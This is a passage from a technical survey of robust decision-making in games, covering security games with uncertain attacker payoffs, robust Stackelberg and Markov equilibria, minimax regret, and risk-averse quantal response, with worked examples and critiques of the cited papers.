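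Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013), in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, point out that it is hard to know exactly how much a terrorist would value a successful attack, even when some targets are clearly more attractive than others. Their model uses exact payoffs for the defender and an interval for each of the attacker's payoffs.

For any given coverage, target i is then worth between vᵢᵐⁱⁿ and vᵢᵐᵃˣ to the attacker. Let R be the largest of the minimum values. The attacker can always get at least R, so it never attacks a target whose maximum is below R. It might attack any other target, because that target could have its highest possible value while all the rest have their lowest. The *potential attack set* is therefore

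Λ = { i : vᵢᵐᵃˣ ≥ R }.

The defender wants the coverage that maximises its lowest expected payoff over the targets in Λ.

### A game with two targets

Suppose there is one guard and two targets, and a failed attack is worth 0 to both players. *Efficient Approximation for Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld and Kreinovich, 2011) used the same simplification in an earlier version of the model.

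| Target | Defender's loss from a successful attack | Attacker's gain, nominal | Attacker's gain, interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 4 to 6 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 4 to 6 |

The guard stands at A with probability c and at B otherwise. An attack on A succeeds with probability 1 − c, and an attack on B with probability c. Under the nominal payoffs, the attacker is indifferent at c = 0.5. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender chooses this coverage and assumes the attacker will attack B, which costs the defender 1 on average. If the attacker values A slightly more than B, it attacks A and the defender loses 5.

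With the intervals, the defender can rule out an attack on A only if A's highest value to the attacker is below B's lowest, which means 6(1 − c) < 4c, or c > 0.6. If the defender sets c just over 0.6, the attacker chooses B and the defender loses just over 1.2, whatever the attacker's true payoffs are within the intervals. A defender who knew nothing about the attacker would play its security strategy, c = 5/6, and lose 1.67 at either target. If the gains may be wrong by up to γ, the defender needs c just over 0.5 + γ/10 and loses about 1 + γ/5. Once γ reaches 10/3, the intervals are so wide that the defender does no better than with its security strategy.

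### How the algorithm works

Λ changes with the coverage, so a single linear program cannot solve the problem. The algorithm of Kiekintveld and colleagues instead picks a loss, checks whether the defender can guarantee it, and narrows the range by halving. To check a loss of 1.25 in the two-target game, it works as follows:

1. Find the coverage each target needs to keep the loss from an attack there to 1.25. This is 0.875 for A and 0.375 for B.
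2. Suppose that B is the target that determines R. With coverage of 0.375, B is worth at least 0.625 × 4 = 2.5 to the attacker, so R = 2.5.
3. Find the coverage that would remove A from Λ. Its highest value, 6(1 − c), falls to 2.5 at c = 0.583. This is cheaper than 0.875, so the defender takes this option.
4. Check that A's lowest value does not exceed R, since A would then determine R instead. This needs coverage of only 0.375.
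5. Add up the coverage. The total is 0.958, which is less than one guard, so the defender can guarantee a loss of 1.25.

For a loss of 1.15, the total is 1.04 if B determines R and higher if A does, so one guard is not enough. Repeated halving leads to a loss of 1.2. Each check tries each of the n targets as the one that determines R, and does a fixed amount of work for each of the others. The running time is therefore proportional to n² log(1/τ), where τ is the permitted error in the answer. The method is fast because the attacker's payoff at a target depends only on the coverage there, so the algorithm can calculate each target's required coverage separately.

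Implementing the 2013 formulas as printed gives wrong results. Their expressions for the required coverage give one minus the correct value, and the pseudocode in both papers finds the midpoint of the search range by subtracting its endpoints instead of adding them.

In tests on random games, the algorithm solved problems with 10,000 targets in half the time an exact mixed-integer program took to solve problems with 300.

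### Comparison with Bayesian methods

The main alternative is a Bayesian Stackelberg game, which puts a probability distribution on the attacker's payoffs. Kiekintveld and colleagues also tested their algorithm on these games, by turning each distribution into an interval around its mean. They generated 300 random games for each of three kinds of distribution and compared the algorithm with a method that samples thousands of possible attackers and one that treats the mean payoffs as exact. They scored each method by the defender's average payoff, which the interval method does not try to maximise.

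The interval method scored highest when payoffs were uniformly distributed. When payoffs followed a bell curve, it did slightly worse than sampling, particularly when uncertainty was high. It was by far the fastest method on large games. Treating the mean payoffs as exact did poorly in every case.

The two-target game suggests why a worst-case method can do well on average. If the attacker is equally likely to value either target more, a defender who sets c = 0.5 loses 5 half of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 3. With coverage just over 0.6, the defender loses only 1.2. But the researchers reported the best of eight interval widths in each setting, while the sampling method had two fixed configurations. The results therefore show that some interval width works well, but a designer still has to find it.

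Payoff intervals can also account for other errors. In *Stop the Compartmentalization*, Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe (2014) allow for wrong payoffs, guards who do not follow the plan exactly, and attackers who misjudge the coverage, all at once. They calculate the attacker's highest value for a target from the lowest coverage it might perceive there, and its lowest value from the highest coverage it might perceive. If the attacker in the two-target game may misjudge each probability by 0.05, the defender has to raise c from 0.6 to 0.65.

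### Followers who choose any nearly optimal action

Suppose each of the attacker's payoffs, for both failed and successful attacks, may be wrong by up to γ. A target's expected value may then be wrong by up to γ, so Λ contains exactly the targets whose nominal value is within 2γ of the best. The defender faces the same problem as a leader whose follower may choose any action with a value within ε = 2γ of the best.

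This condition applies to each action separately, as does the condition for well-supported equilibria in the previous section. The row player in Samuelson's game can therefore keep playing T until the reward error reaches 0.5, but it is not protected if the column player sometimes plays R by mistake.

*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) turned this condition into an algorithm called COBRA. It finds the commitment that gives the leader the highest payoff when the follower takes the most harmful action within the slack. COBRA also has a parameter α for *anchoring*, the tendency of people with little information to treat all possibilities as equally likely. The follower's estimate of the leader's strategy is modeled as a weighted average, with weight α on equal probabilities and 1 − α on the true ones.

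Gan and colleagues developed the theory of a leader who faces such a follower. In a *robust Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader commits to a strategy that maximises the leader's lowest payoff over all follower actions that are less than ε (δ in their notation) worse for the follower than its best action. They prove that such an equilibrium exists in every game for every positive ε.

The existence of a best commitment depends on leaving out actions that are exactly ε worse. If the set included them, the leader might have to shift a little probability to exclude a harmful action. A smaller nonzero shift would always be better, so there would be no best commitment. This happens in the two-target game, where Λ includes ties and the defender needs c to be just over 0.6.

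### The inducibility gap

How much the leader must give up depends on how strongly it can make the follower prefer a particular action. For each follower action, find the commitment that gives it the largest lead over its closest competitor. The *inducibility gap*, Δ, is the smallest of these leads:

Δ = min over actions j of [ max over commitments x of the lead of j under x ].

Gan and colleagues define Δ correctly in words, but their formula reverses the order of the maximum and minimum. As written, the formula would require a single commitment to make every action the follower's favourite at once.

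When ε is below Δ and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the leader's robust value is at least

u_SSE − ε/Δ,

where u_SSE is its payoff in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. To see why, let x\* be the commitment in that equilibrium and j\* the response it relies on. There is another commitment, x′, under which j\* leads by at least Δ. The leader can play x\* with weight 1 − ε/Δ and x′ with weight ε/Δ. Under x\*, j\* is at worst tied for best, so in the mixture it leads by at least ε and is the only action left in the set. The leader gives up at most the weight it moved to x′, which is ε/Δ.

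In the matching game from the first section, U makes X better than Y by 1, and D makes Y better than X by 1, so Δ = 1. With this recipe, the leader plays U with probability (1 − ε)/2 and guarantees itself 3.5 − ε/2. Under the previous section's limit on average regret, the leader could guarantee only 3.5 − 2√ε for small slacks.

Gan and colleagues also prove that the robust value never rises as the slack grows, and that it lies between the security value and u_SSE. If Δ is positive, the robust value changes continuously while the slack is below Δ and approaches u_SSE as the slack shrinks to zero, but it may jump when the slack is at or above Δ. In the matching game, the leader can still guarantee 3 at a slack of exactly 1 by always playing D. With any larger slack, the leader cannot rule out either response, and its guarantee drops to 2.

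Samuelson's game has an inducibility gap of −1 because R is never the better action, whatever the row player does. Analyses of perfectly rational followers often delete such actions, since the follower never plays them. Deleting R would remove the whole problem. The ε/Δ bound does not apply to Samuelson's game, and the robust value falls from 100 to 99 as the slack passes 1.

A designer cannot avoid the computation by using one of the simpler policies. In an example from Gan and colleagues, the strong Stackelberg commitment and the security strategy both have a worst-case value at least 0.25 below the robust optimum, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their exact algorithm solves a linear program for each region, and the number of regions can double with every extra follower action. They also prove that, with n follower actions, even getting within 1/(2n) of the optimum is NP-hard. Their approximation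 algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. The fast method for security games relies on a structure that general Stackelberg games lack.

### Limiting losses in proportion to the deviation

A fixed slack doesn't protect the leader from a follower who deviates slightly more than expected. With a slack of 0.9 in Samuelson's game, COBRA recommends T, and a column player who ignores a one-point difference can still make the row player lose 50.

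Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed an alternative in 2012. Their algorithm, MATCH, has no cutoff. For every possible deviation from the follower's best response, it requires that

leader's loss ≤ β × follower's loss.

It then maximises the leader's payoff under the best response. If β is 0, the leader gets the same guarantee as from its security strategy. A large enough β gives the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In Samuelson's game, if the column player switches from L to R, it loses 1 point and the row player loses 50p, where p is the probability of T. The constraint is 50p ≤ β, so with β = 1 the row player chooses T only 2 percent of the time.

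MATCH allows the leader to lose a lot if the follower would have to give up much of its own payoff to cause that loss. This makes sense for a careless opponent, who is more likely to overlook a small difference in payoff than a large one. But if the nominal payoffs are badly wrong, an action that looks very bad for the follower may be its favourite, and the leader's loss can then be large.

### Experiments with people

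Pita and colleagues tested COBRA in a game modelled on Los Angeles airport, in which three pirates guard eight doors and a player tries to steal the treasure behind one of them. In the main experiment, 178 engineering students each played 14 games. They started with $8 and won or lost 15 cents per point. Before choosing a door, they saw 0, 5 or 20 rounds of the pirates' behaviour, or the exact probabilities. Further experiments brought the total to 218 people and 2,960 games.

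COBRA used a slack of 2.5 points, which allowed for three or four of the eight doors. Its main competitor was DOBSS, a program in use at the airport that assumes a perfectly rational attacker. In the first of four payoff tables, when students knew the exact probabilities, the pirates averaged −2.19 points with DOBSS and −0.33 with a version of COBRA that included anchoring. Against DOBSS, only 12.5 percent of students chose a door at least as good for the pirates as the one DOBSS predicted. Against COBRA without anchoring, 70 percent chose a door that gave the pirates at least their calculated guarantee.

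The payoff tables somewhat favoured COBRA. The researchers designed three of the four so that small deviations by the player would hurt the pirates, and the fourth was zero-sum, where the slack makes no difference. In the third table, where deviations did less harm than in the first two, DOBSS was significantly better than every other method when students knew the exact probabilities. In a later test with 40 new students, a version of COBRA with a different α beat DOBSS, averaging −1.35 to DOBSS's −1.5.

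Anchoring also makes the results harder to interpret. If people know the exact probabilities, α should be zero, but positive values often worked better. The slack alone improved on DOBSS in the first two tables when students saw at least 20 rounds, but it cannot account for all of COBRA's advantage.

Pita and colleagues tested MATCH with 363 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who played 8,823 games of a similar kind. They compared it with BRQR, an algorithm based on *quantal response*, which models people as choosing better actions more often but not always. Over 100 new payoff tables, MATCH earned significantly more on 42 and BRQR on 6, with no significant difference on the other 52. On four older tables, MATCH did better on two and tied on two.

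BRQR's predictions did not fit people's choices in 83 of the 100 new tables. The researchers therefore took 15 tables where MATCH had won, re-estimated BRQR's parameter for each, and tested both algorithms again with 41 people. MATCH won eight and tied seven, even though its β stayed at 1.

A better model of the attacker reversed the result. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) kept the random element of quantal response but replaced expected value with a weighted sum of coverage, attacker reward and attacker penalty. They learned the weights from 33 people's choices in ten games. The new model's predictions fitted 51 of the 100 tables, while those of ordinary quantal response fitted 8. In 22 new tables, the algorithm based on the new model beat MATCH 13 times and lost once.

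Part of that advantage came from the data on how people behave, which can also help a robust method. When Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the same weighted sum and used the learned model to choose β, the new algorithm's lead shrank to five wins against three.

These experiments mostly measure protection against careless choices. The experimenters set the players' payoffs and paid them accordingly, so the leader knew what each player stood to gain. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well a slack of 2.5 points, or a β of 1, would protect a leader who had misjudged the follower's goals.

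### Minimising regret instead of maximising the guarantee

*Minimax regret* is another way to choose a policy under the same uncertainty. A policy's regret is how much more the principal could have earned by committing to the best policy for the opponent's true payoffs. The principal chooses the policy whose largest regret, across the payoffs the opponent might have, is smallest. This definition of regret differs from the earlier one for an agent, which holds the other players' behaviour fixed.

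Suppose the row player in Samuelson's game knows that the column player always prefers the same action, but not whether it is L or R. If the row player chooses T with probability p, its regret is 1 − p against L and 49p against R. Its largest regret is minimised at p = 1/50, where both regrets are 0.98. Maximising the guaranteed payoff instead gives p = 0, with a largest regret of 1.

Even this small difference disappears if the errors can vary from cell to cell. With a reward error just above 0.5, the column player might prefer L against T but R against B. At p = 1/50 it may then choose R, which gives the row player 98.02, whereas committing to T would have earned 100. This regret of 1.98 makes B the best choice under both criteria.

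The two criteria always agree if the best attainable payoff is the same for every possible opponent, because regret is then a constant minus the payoff. They also agree in the two-target game, where the sudden loss from an attack on A outweighs everything else. They differ most when some opponents would do great harm whatever the principal did. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2014), in *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty*, give an example with one guard and three targets:

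| Target | Defender's payoff with a guard | Defender's payoff without a guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −7 |
| 2 | 5 | −6 |
| 3 | 3 | −5 |

At each target, the attacker gets between 0 and 10 for a successful attack and between −4 and 0 for a failed one, so it might attack any of them. The defender maximises its guaranteed payoff, −6, by always guarding target 1. But the guard improves the result there by only one point, and if the attacker chooses target 2, the defender gets −6 when it could have had 5, a regret of 11. The minimax-regret strategy guards the three targets with probabilities 0.34, 0.44 and 0.22. The largest regret falls to 6.2, while the guaranteed payoff drops only from −6 to −6.66.

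Minimax regret therefore suits a designer who wants to avoid missing large gains, while maximising the guaranteed payoff suits one who must stay above a minimum. Regret is also harder to compute, because every possible set of attacker payoffs has its own best commitment. Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm took about ten minutes for 50 targets, even with approximations.

Regret can also guide a designer who can obtain more information. Nguyen and colleagues let the defender ask an analyst whether the attacker's reward and penalty at a target lie above or below the middle of their intervals. Some answers are much more useful than others. In the two-target game, learning that the attacker gains at most 5 from A would reduce the required c to just over 0.56 and the loss to about 1.11, while learning that it gains at least 5 would not change the coverage.

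Their most effective strategy was to ask about the target whose answer would, on average, reduce the largest regret most. This was too slow for games with 20 targets, but a quicker approximation still reduced regret in those games significantly faster than random questions did. Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues later worked with the Uganda Wildlife Authority to apply regret and this kind of questioning to games about protecting wildlife, in *Making the most of our regrets*.

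## Letting every player hedge: robust and smoothed equilibria

Training against harmful responses and bounding an attacker's payoffs both protect only the principal, while the other players pursue their own rewards or try to hurt it. But real agents face uncertainty too. For example, a taxpayer who is unsure what extra work will earn may also play safe. A third approach defines equilibrium so that every simulated player guards against uncertainty. Whether this helps the principal depends on what the players are unsure about. In the most common version, each player guards against errors in its own reward, which does little for a principal who has misjudged another player's reward.

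### Robust games

Aghassi and Bertsimas introduced *robust games* in 2006. Player i does not know its payoff table exactly. It knows only that the table belongs to a set Uᵢ, and it has no probabilities for the members of that set. It therefore judges joint play x by its lowest expected payoff:

Vᵢ(x) = min over r in Uᵢ of r(x).

In a *robust equilibrium*, no player i can raise Vᵢ by changing only its own strategy. *Robust games* (Radi, 2017) extends the model from payoff tables to a broader class of payoff functions and proves that every robust equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium of the nominal game, for a suitable ε.

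A short calculation gives the value of ε. Suppose Uᵢ contains the nominal reward uᵢ, and every other member is within γ of it. If x is a robust equilibrium and b is any action that player i might switch to, then

uᵢ(x) ≥ Vᵢ(x) ≥ Vᵢ(b, x₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(b, x₋ᵢ) − γ.

The first inequality holds because the nominal reward is one of those the player considers, the second because x is a robust equilibrium, and the third because no reward in the set is more than γ below the nominal one. The player's regret under the nominal rewards is therefore at most γ, so a principal who trains against all near-equilibria with a slack of γ is already protected against followers who hedge in this way.

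Zhang, Sun and colleagues brought the idea to multi-agent reinforcement learning in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2020). In a *robust Markov game*, each agent has a set of possible rewards at every state, and the transition probabilities may be uncertain too. They add an extra player, "nature", that picks the worst case for each agent from these uncertainty sets. They prove that a robust equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions and the uncertainty sets are compact (closed and bounded).

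Their training method gives each agent two neural networks. One is the agent's policy, which learns to raise the agent's return. The other acts as nature, choosing the agent's rewards from the uncertainty set, and learns to lower that return. In several cooperative and competitive test environments with uncertain models, the method outperformed methods that ignored the uncertainty.

Nature may choose a different worst case for each agent, and these worst cases can contradict each other. In a zero-sum game whose payoffs may be wrong by up to γ, one player's worst case is a true payoff γ lower than the nominal one, and the other's is a true payoff γ higher. Their guaranteed values therefore add up to −2γ instead of 0. Roch and Wang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, point out that a zero-sum game must therefore be treated as general-sum once its transitions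 are uncertain. They also construct a three-state zero-sum game in which players who maximize long-run average reward have no robust equilibrium in stationary policies, meaning policies that do not change over time.

### Rectangular uncertainty sets

Most algorithms for robust Markov games need the uncertainty set to be *rectangular*. In an *s-rectangular* set, the rewards at one state do not restrict the possible rewards at another. An *(s, a)-rectangular* set also lets the reward for each joint action vary separately. In Samuelson's game, which has one state, a set that gives each of the four payoffs its own interval is (s, a)-rectangular. A set that limits the sum of the four squared errors is only s-rectangular, because a large error in one payoff leaves less room for errors in the others.

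Rectangularity lets an algorithm work backwards from the last step and solve for the worst case one state at a time. Without it, even the single-agent problem can be NP-hard, as Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026) note in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*.

The drawback of a rectangular set is that it includes implausible combinations. A designer may not know how much a driver dislikes braking, but the driver presumably dislikes it about equally at every junction. A rectangular set also contains drivers who hate braking at one junction and enjoy it at the next, including in whatever pattern does the most harm. The resulting policy may therefore be more cautious than the designer's uncertainty justifies.

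### Hedging as a penalty

A player who hedges against errors in its reward behaves like one who is sure of its reward but receives a penalty that depends on how everyone plays. McMahan, Artiglio and Xie proved this equivalence for Markov games with s-rectangular uncertainty sets in *Roping in Uncertainty* (2024).

For a game with one state, the argument takes two lines. Let R be the set of possible errors, so that the true payoff at outcome a is u(a) + E(a) for some E in R, and let x(a) be the probability of outcome a. The player's worst-case payoff is

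min over E in R of Σₐ x(a)[u(a) + E(a)] = u(x) − σ(−x),

where σ(y) = max over E in R of Σₐ y(a)E(a).

The function σ is the *support function* of R, and σ(y) is the largest value that a sum of the errors weighted by y can take. The term σ(−x) is a *regulariser*, a penalty that depends on the policy. Since the two sides are equal for every x, the robust equilibria are exactly the equilibria of the penalised game. McMahan and colleagues extend the result to games with many steps by applying it at each state in turn, so existing algorithms for regularised games can also solve robust ones.

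The simplest uncertainty set lets every payoff be wrong by up to γ in either direction. The worst case then lowers every payoff by γ, however the players behave. Because the outcome probabilities sum to one, every strategy's expected payoff also falls by γ, so no player has a reason to change its play.

Samuelson's game therefore keeps its fragile equilibrium at T and L, however large γ is. With γ = 0.51, the row player chooses T because it guarantees 99.49, while B guarantees 98.49. The column player chooses L over R for the same reason. But an actual error of 0.51 in the column player's nominal rewards can still leave the row player with 50.

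When the intervals have different widths, the worst case is an ordinary game with every payoff at the bottom of its interval, and the players' strategies can change. McMahan and colleagues use this to encode any two-player game as a zero-sum robust game, which proves that finding a robust equilibrium is PPAD-hard, or roughly as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in general.

### A set that does change play

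Suppose instead that a player's squared errors, added over the four cells, come to at most ρ². The worst errors are then largest in the cells that the players reach most often, and the penalty works out as

ρ × ‖xᵢ‖ × ‖x₋ᵢ‖,

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. It is 1 for a player who always chooses the same action and about 0.71 for one who mixes two actions equally. Mixing therefore reduces the penalty. A player who always ends up in the same cell is fully exposed to an error there, while one who spreads its play is less exposed.

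In Samuelson's game, shifting a little probability to the worse action lowers a player's payoff by 1 point per unit of probability and reduces the penalty by at most ρ. If ρ is 1 or less, mixing gives no net gain, so T and L remain the only robust equilibrium. If ρ = 2, the only robust equilibrium has the row player always choosing B and the column player choosing R 31 percent of the time. Against B, this mixture guarantees the column player about 98.2, while always choosing L would guarantee 98. The row player would average only about 84 by choosing T against that mixture.

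At ρ = 2, the row player's policy is safe, but only because the column player, hedging against errors in its own payoffs, sometimes chooses R. Smaller sets do not give this protection. Suppose the column player's true payoff is 0.51 lower at (T, L) and 0.51 higher at (T, R), so the errors have a total size of √(2 × 0.51²) ≈ 0.72. These errors are within the set for ρ = 0.9 and make the column player switch to R, but the row player still chooses T in the robust equilibrium for ρ = 0.9.

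### Errors in someone else's reward

Zhang and colleagues motivate their model with a self-driving car that cannot know the other cars' rewards exactly. But in their equations, each agent takes the worst case over its own reward, and the other agents' rewards affect that calculation only through the policies those agents have learned. Those policies come from agents that are cautious about the nominal reward, so no simulated car ever behaves like one with a different reward.

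A robust equilibrium suits a designer who is unsure of the principal's own reward, or who believes that real agents are unsure of theirs and respond cautiously. A principal who doubts the other agents' rewards instead needs its own worst-case payoff over the ways they might behave, which the two previous approaches look for.

The same limit applies to *entropy regularisation*, a common technique that gives agents a small bonus for acting randomly. McMahan and colleagues include it among the regularisers that make policies robust. The set of errors they print for it has the wrong sign and would penalise randomness, but their conclusion still holds because another set gives the right bonus. If η is the weight on the bonus, an entropy-regularised agent maximises its worst-case payoff over all errors E(b) in its own reward, one for each of its actions b, such that the average of exp(−E(b)/η)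 over those actions is at most 1. With two actions, such an error can lower the reward for either one by at most 0.69η.

### Players who are noisy and risk-averse

An equilibrium concept can protect the principal against wrong assumptions about another agent's reward only if it makes the principal treat that agent's behaviour as uncertain. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2025) proposed such a concept, the *risk-averse quantal response equilibrium*, in *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics*. It combines the observations that people make mistakes and that they dislike risk.

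The mistakes follow quantal response, the model of noisy choice used in the BRQR algorithm. Its most common form, the *logit* response, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(value/η), where η sets the amount of noise. This is the strategy an agent chooses when it gets an entropy bonus with weight η.

For risk aversion, each player imagines that the others may not behave as expected. Player i chooses its strategy xᵢ to maximise

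min over p of [ uᵢ(xᵢ, p) + D(p, x₋ᵢ)/τ ] + η × entropy(xᵢ).

Here p is the harmful behaviour that the player imagines from the others, x₋ᵢ is how they actually behave in the equilibrium, and D measures how far p is from x₋ᵢ. The parameter τ sets the degree of risk aversion. As τ goes to 0, the penalty on any departure from x₋ᵢ becomes prohibitive, and the player maximises its expected payoff plus the bonus. As τ grows, the player prepares for anything the others might do. Mazumdar and colleagues allow many choices of D. A standard one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/x), which is infinite if p uses an action that x never uses.

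Suppose we use this divergence in Samuelson's game, with η = 0.2 and τ = 0.1. The column player's payoff does not depend on the row player's action, so its risk aversion has no effect, and it chooses R by mistake with probability 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.7 percent. A noisy but risk-neutral row player would choose T 97 percent of the time, but risk aversion lowers this to 26 percent.

| Row player | Probability of T | Payoff against L | Payoff against R |
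|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, risk-neutral | 0.97 | 99.97 | 52 |
| Noisy, risk-averse | 0.26 | 99.26 | 86 |

Risk aversion lowers the row player's payoff by less than a point if the column player has the assumed rewards, and raises it by about 35 points if the column player in fact prefers R. This works only because the simulated column player's choices are noisy. The noise gives every response some probability, and risk aversion then gives the harmful ones more weight. If the simulated column player never chose R, the divergence would be infinite for any behaviour that includes R, and no amount of risk aversion would make the row player consider it.

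This approach turns out to be closely related to training against near-equilibria. Under a logit response, the logarithm of an action's probability falls by 1/η for every point that the action costs the follower. For a single follower with A actions, the imagined adversary's penalty is therefore

D(p, x)/τ = (follower's regret under p)/(τη) + a remainder of at most (log A)/τ in size.

The first term is the penalty in the Lagrangian of Zhao and colleagues, with a multiplier of λ = 1/(τη). The example has λ = 50, the value at which their adversarial column player is indifferent between L and R when the row player chooses T. In both methods, a harmful response gets less weight the more it would reduce the follower's own reward. Zhao and colleagues adjust λ until the follower's regret matches a chosen slack, whereas here the designer sets τ and η directly. Neither parameter has a simple relation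 to the reward error γ.

### How well the model fits people, and when it is solvable

Mazumdar and colleagues show that players who repeatedly adjust their strategies can find this equilibrium if they are noisy and risk-averse enough. They give each player an adversary who chooses p, and have all players and adversaries use *no-regret* learning, which shrinks a player's average regret to zero over time. With two players, the average strategies form such an equilibrium if η₁η₂ is large enough compared with the players' risk aversion. For some choices of noise and divergence, the condition is η₁η₂τ₁τ₂ ≥ 1. The condition does not depend on the payoffs, so a designer can check it before knowing the game.

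This condition requires a lot of caution. In the Samuelson example, the product is only 0.0004. That game is easy to solve anyway because the column player always prefers L. In a harder game, the theorem would not cover players like these.

As evidence that the condition is realistic, Mazumdar and colleagues looked for parameters that satisfy it and reproduce people's average play in 13 matching-pennies games from laboratory studies. In every game, they found parameters that did so to within 1 percent. But this close fit is not surprising, because the model has two parameters per player and there is only one observed frequency per player in each game. A stronger test would fit the parameters on some games and predict play in others.

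### Smooth dependence on payoffs

A best response can jump when payoffs change slightly, but a noisy response changes gradually. Suppose η = 0.2 and the column player's rewards shift towards R by an error of γ. The player's probability of choosing R rises from 0.7 percent at γ = 0 to 8 percent at γ = 0.25, 27 percent at γ = 0.4 and 50 percent at γ = 0.5.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general bound. If the estimated payoffs change by at most d, the equilibrium policies change by at most a constant times d, a property called *Lipschitz* dependence. The constant shrinks as noise or risk aversion increases, but increasing either also lowers performance somewhat when the model is right.

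Their main concern is errors that arise during learning. An algorithm that estimates future payoffs always makes small errors, and if it then solves for a Nash equilibrium at every step, those errors can make it jump between equilibria. In their example, two players earn 1 each if both choose the first action, z each if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. A rule that picks the better equilibrium switches from the first action to the second as z rises above 1.

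The smoothed equilibrium is not always unique. Gonzales and colleagues treat it as unique because each player has only one best strategy against any given behaviour of the others, but in their own example with z = 1, risk-neutral players with a noise level of 0.1 have three equilibria. Both players may almost always choose the first action, almost always choose the second, or choose each with equal probability. A little risk aversion does not remove the first two. The bound therefore needs an extra condition that rules out multiple equilibria, such as enough noise relative to the payoffs.

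The bound limits how far the computed policies move when the payoffs change, and it covers the other players' policies only on the assumption that they respond with the same kind of noise. A real column player who optimises exactly will still switch from L to R all at once. In that case, risk aversion protects the row player by keeping its probability of playing T low.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners

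Gonzales and colleagues tested their algorithm in two games by training agents together and then changing the partner. They compared it to a version with noise but no risk aversion, and to an earlier algorithm that solves for a Nash equilibrium at every step.

The first game was a version of *Stag Hunt* on a 9-by-9 grid, in which two agents each collect a stag or a hare and then interact. A hare yields 2 whatever the other agent holds, while a stag yields 4 if the other agent also holds a stag and 0 otherwise. The stag is like T in Samuelson's game, since it yields more only if the other player cooperates. Agents with little risk aversion learned to hunt stags and together earned nearly 60 per episode, while strongly risk-averse agents collected hares and earned about 20.

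The researchers then made the partner take a fixed action, such as always moving in one direction, with some probability at each step. The hare hunters kept most of their return at every noise level, while the stag hunters' return fell sharply. But these results are percentages of each team's return with its normal partner. A team that starts at 60 can lose almost two thirds of its return and still do better than one that starts at 20.

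Stag Hunt also shows a drawback of making every player hedge. If only the principal were risk-averse, it would weigh the benefit of a stag against the chance that its partner fails to cooperate. When the simulated partner is risk-averse too, it is more likely to hunt hares, which makes hunting stags worse for the principal. The principal may then learn not to cooperate, even with a real partner that would have.

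The second game was *Overcooked*, in which two agents share a small kitchen and earn a reward of 20 for each onion soup they deliver. With their usual partners, all the risk-averse agents did about as well as the noisy, risk-neutral ones, and the Nash-based agents did slightly worse. When the partner took a fixed action 30 percent of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60 to 80 percent of their return, while the Nash-based agents, the risk-neutral ones and those with little risk aversion all kept less than 40 percent.

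Agents trained by different algorithms then played with partners they had not trained with. The risk-averse agents earned at least as much as their partners in nearly every pairing, and moderately risk-averse ones earned two to three times as much as Nash-based partners. Noise alone gave no such advantage. Both agents get the same reward for a delivery, so the difference between partners presumably comes from the smaller rewards for steps such as putting an onion in the pot. An agent can earn more of these by doing more of the work, even if the pair delivers no more soup, so it is unclear how much better the pairs cooked.

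The evidence is also thin. The paper's appendix reports a single random seed for the Stag Hunt experiments, although the caption to the training curves mentions five, and results from one training run may depend heavily on chance. In both games, the partners' rewards were the ones assumed in training, and only their behaviour was unfamiliar. The Overcooked results suggest that risk aversion helps with partners who act unexpectedly, which is how an agent with a different reward would look to the principal. But an agent with different goals would deviate in a consistent direction and respond to what the principal does, and neither kind of test partner was built to do that.

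### Uncertain transitions

Most recent theory on robust Markov games deals with uncertainty about the environment rather than the players' goals. *Distributionally robust* Markov games let the transition probabilities vary within a set distance of their nominal values, and each agent maximises its worst-case return. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (2024) motivates this approach with a game between a fisherman and the officials who police illegal fishing, in which an equilibrium learned in simulation can fail badly when the real environment is slightly different. Later work has mainly reduced the data needed and extended the methods to larger games. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, replace tables of values with general function classes such as neural networks.

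One line of this work makes the uncertainty set depend on the other players' behaviour. The usual (s, a)-rectangular set places a separate ball of possible transitions around every joint action. In *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Gai and colleagues (2025) instead build sets they call *fictitious*, with one ball for each of a single agent's own actions. Each ball is centred on the transition probabilities averaged over what the other agents are likely to do, so its centre moves whenever they change their policies.

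Shi and colleagues argue that this is closer to how people think, since people worry about the overall outcome of what others do rather than each combination of actions separately. It also needs less data, because the number of samples grows with the sum of the agents' numbers of actions instead of their product, as Gai and Shi (2026) explain in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*. For four agents with seven actions each, the sum is 28 and the product is 2,401. They also extend the method to games with very large or infinite state spaces.

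A fictitious set gives some protection against changes in the other players' behaviour. If they depart from their expected policies with probability q, the average transition probabilities shift by at most q in total variation (the largest change in the probability of any event). A ball of radius q therefore covers the effect on the next state, but not the effect on the agent's immediate reward, which these models still calculate from the expected policies. In Samuelson's game, which ends after one move, the set would give the row player no protection. In a longer game, covering a follower's complete switch to another action may require a radius of 1, which admits every possible transition.

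## Sampling other agents' goals, or learning them

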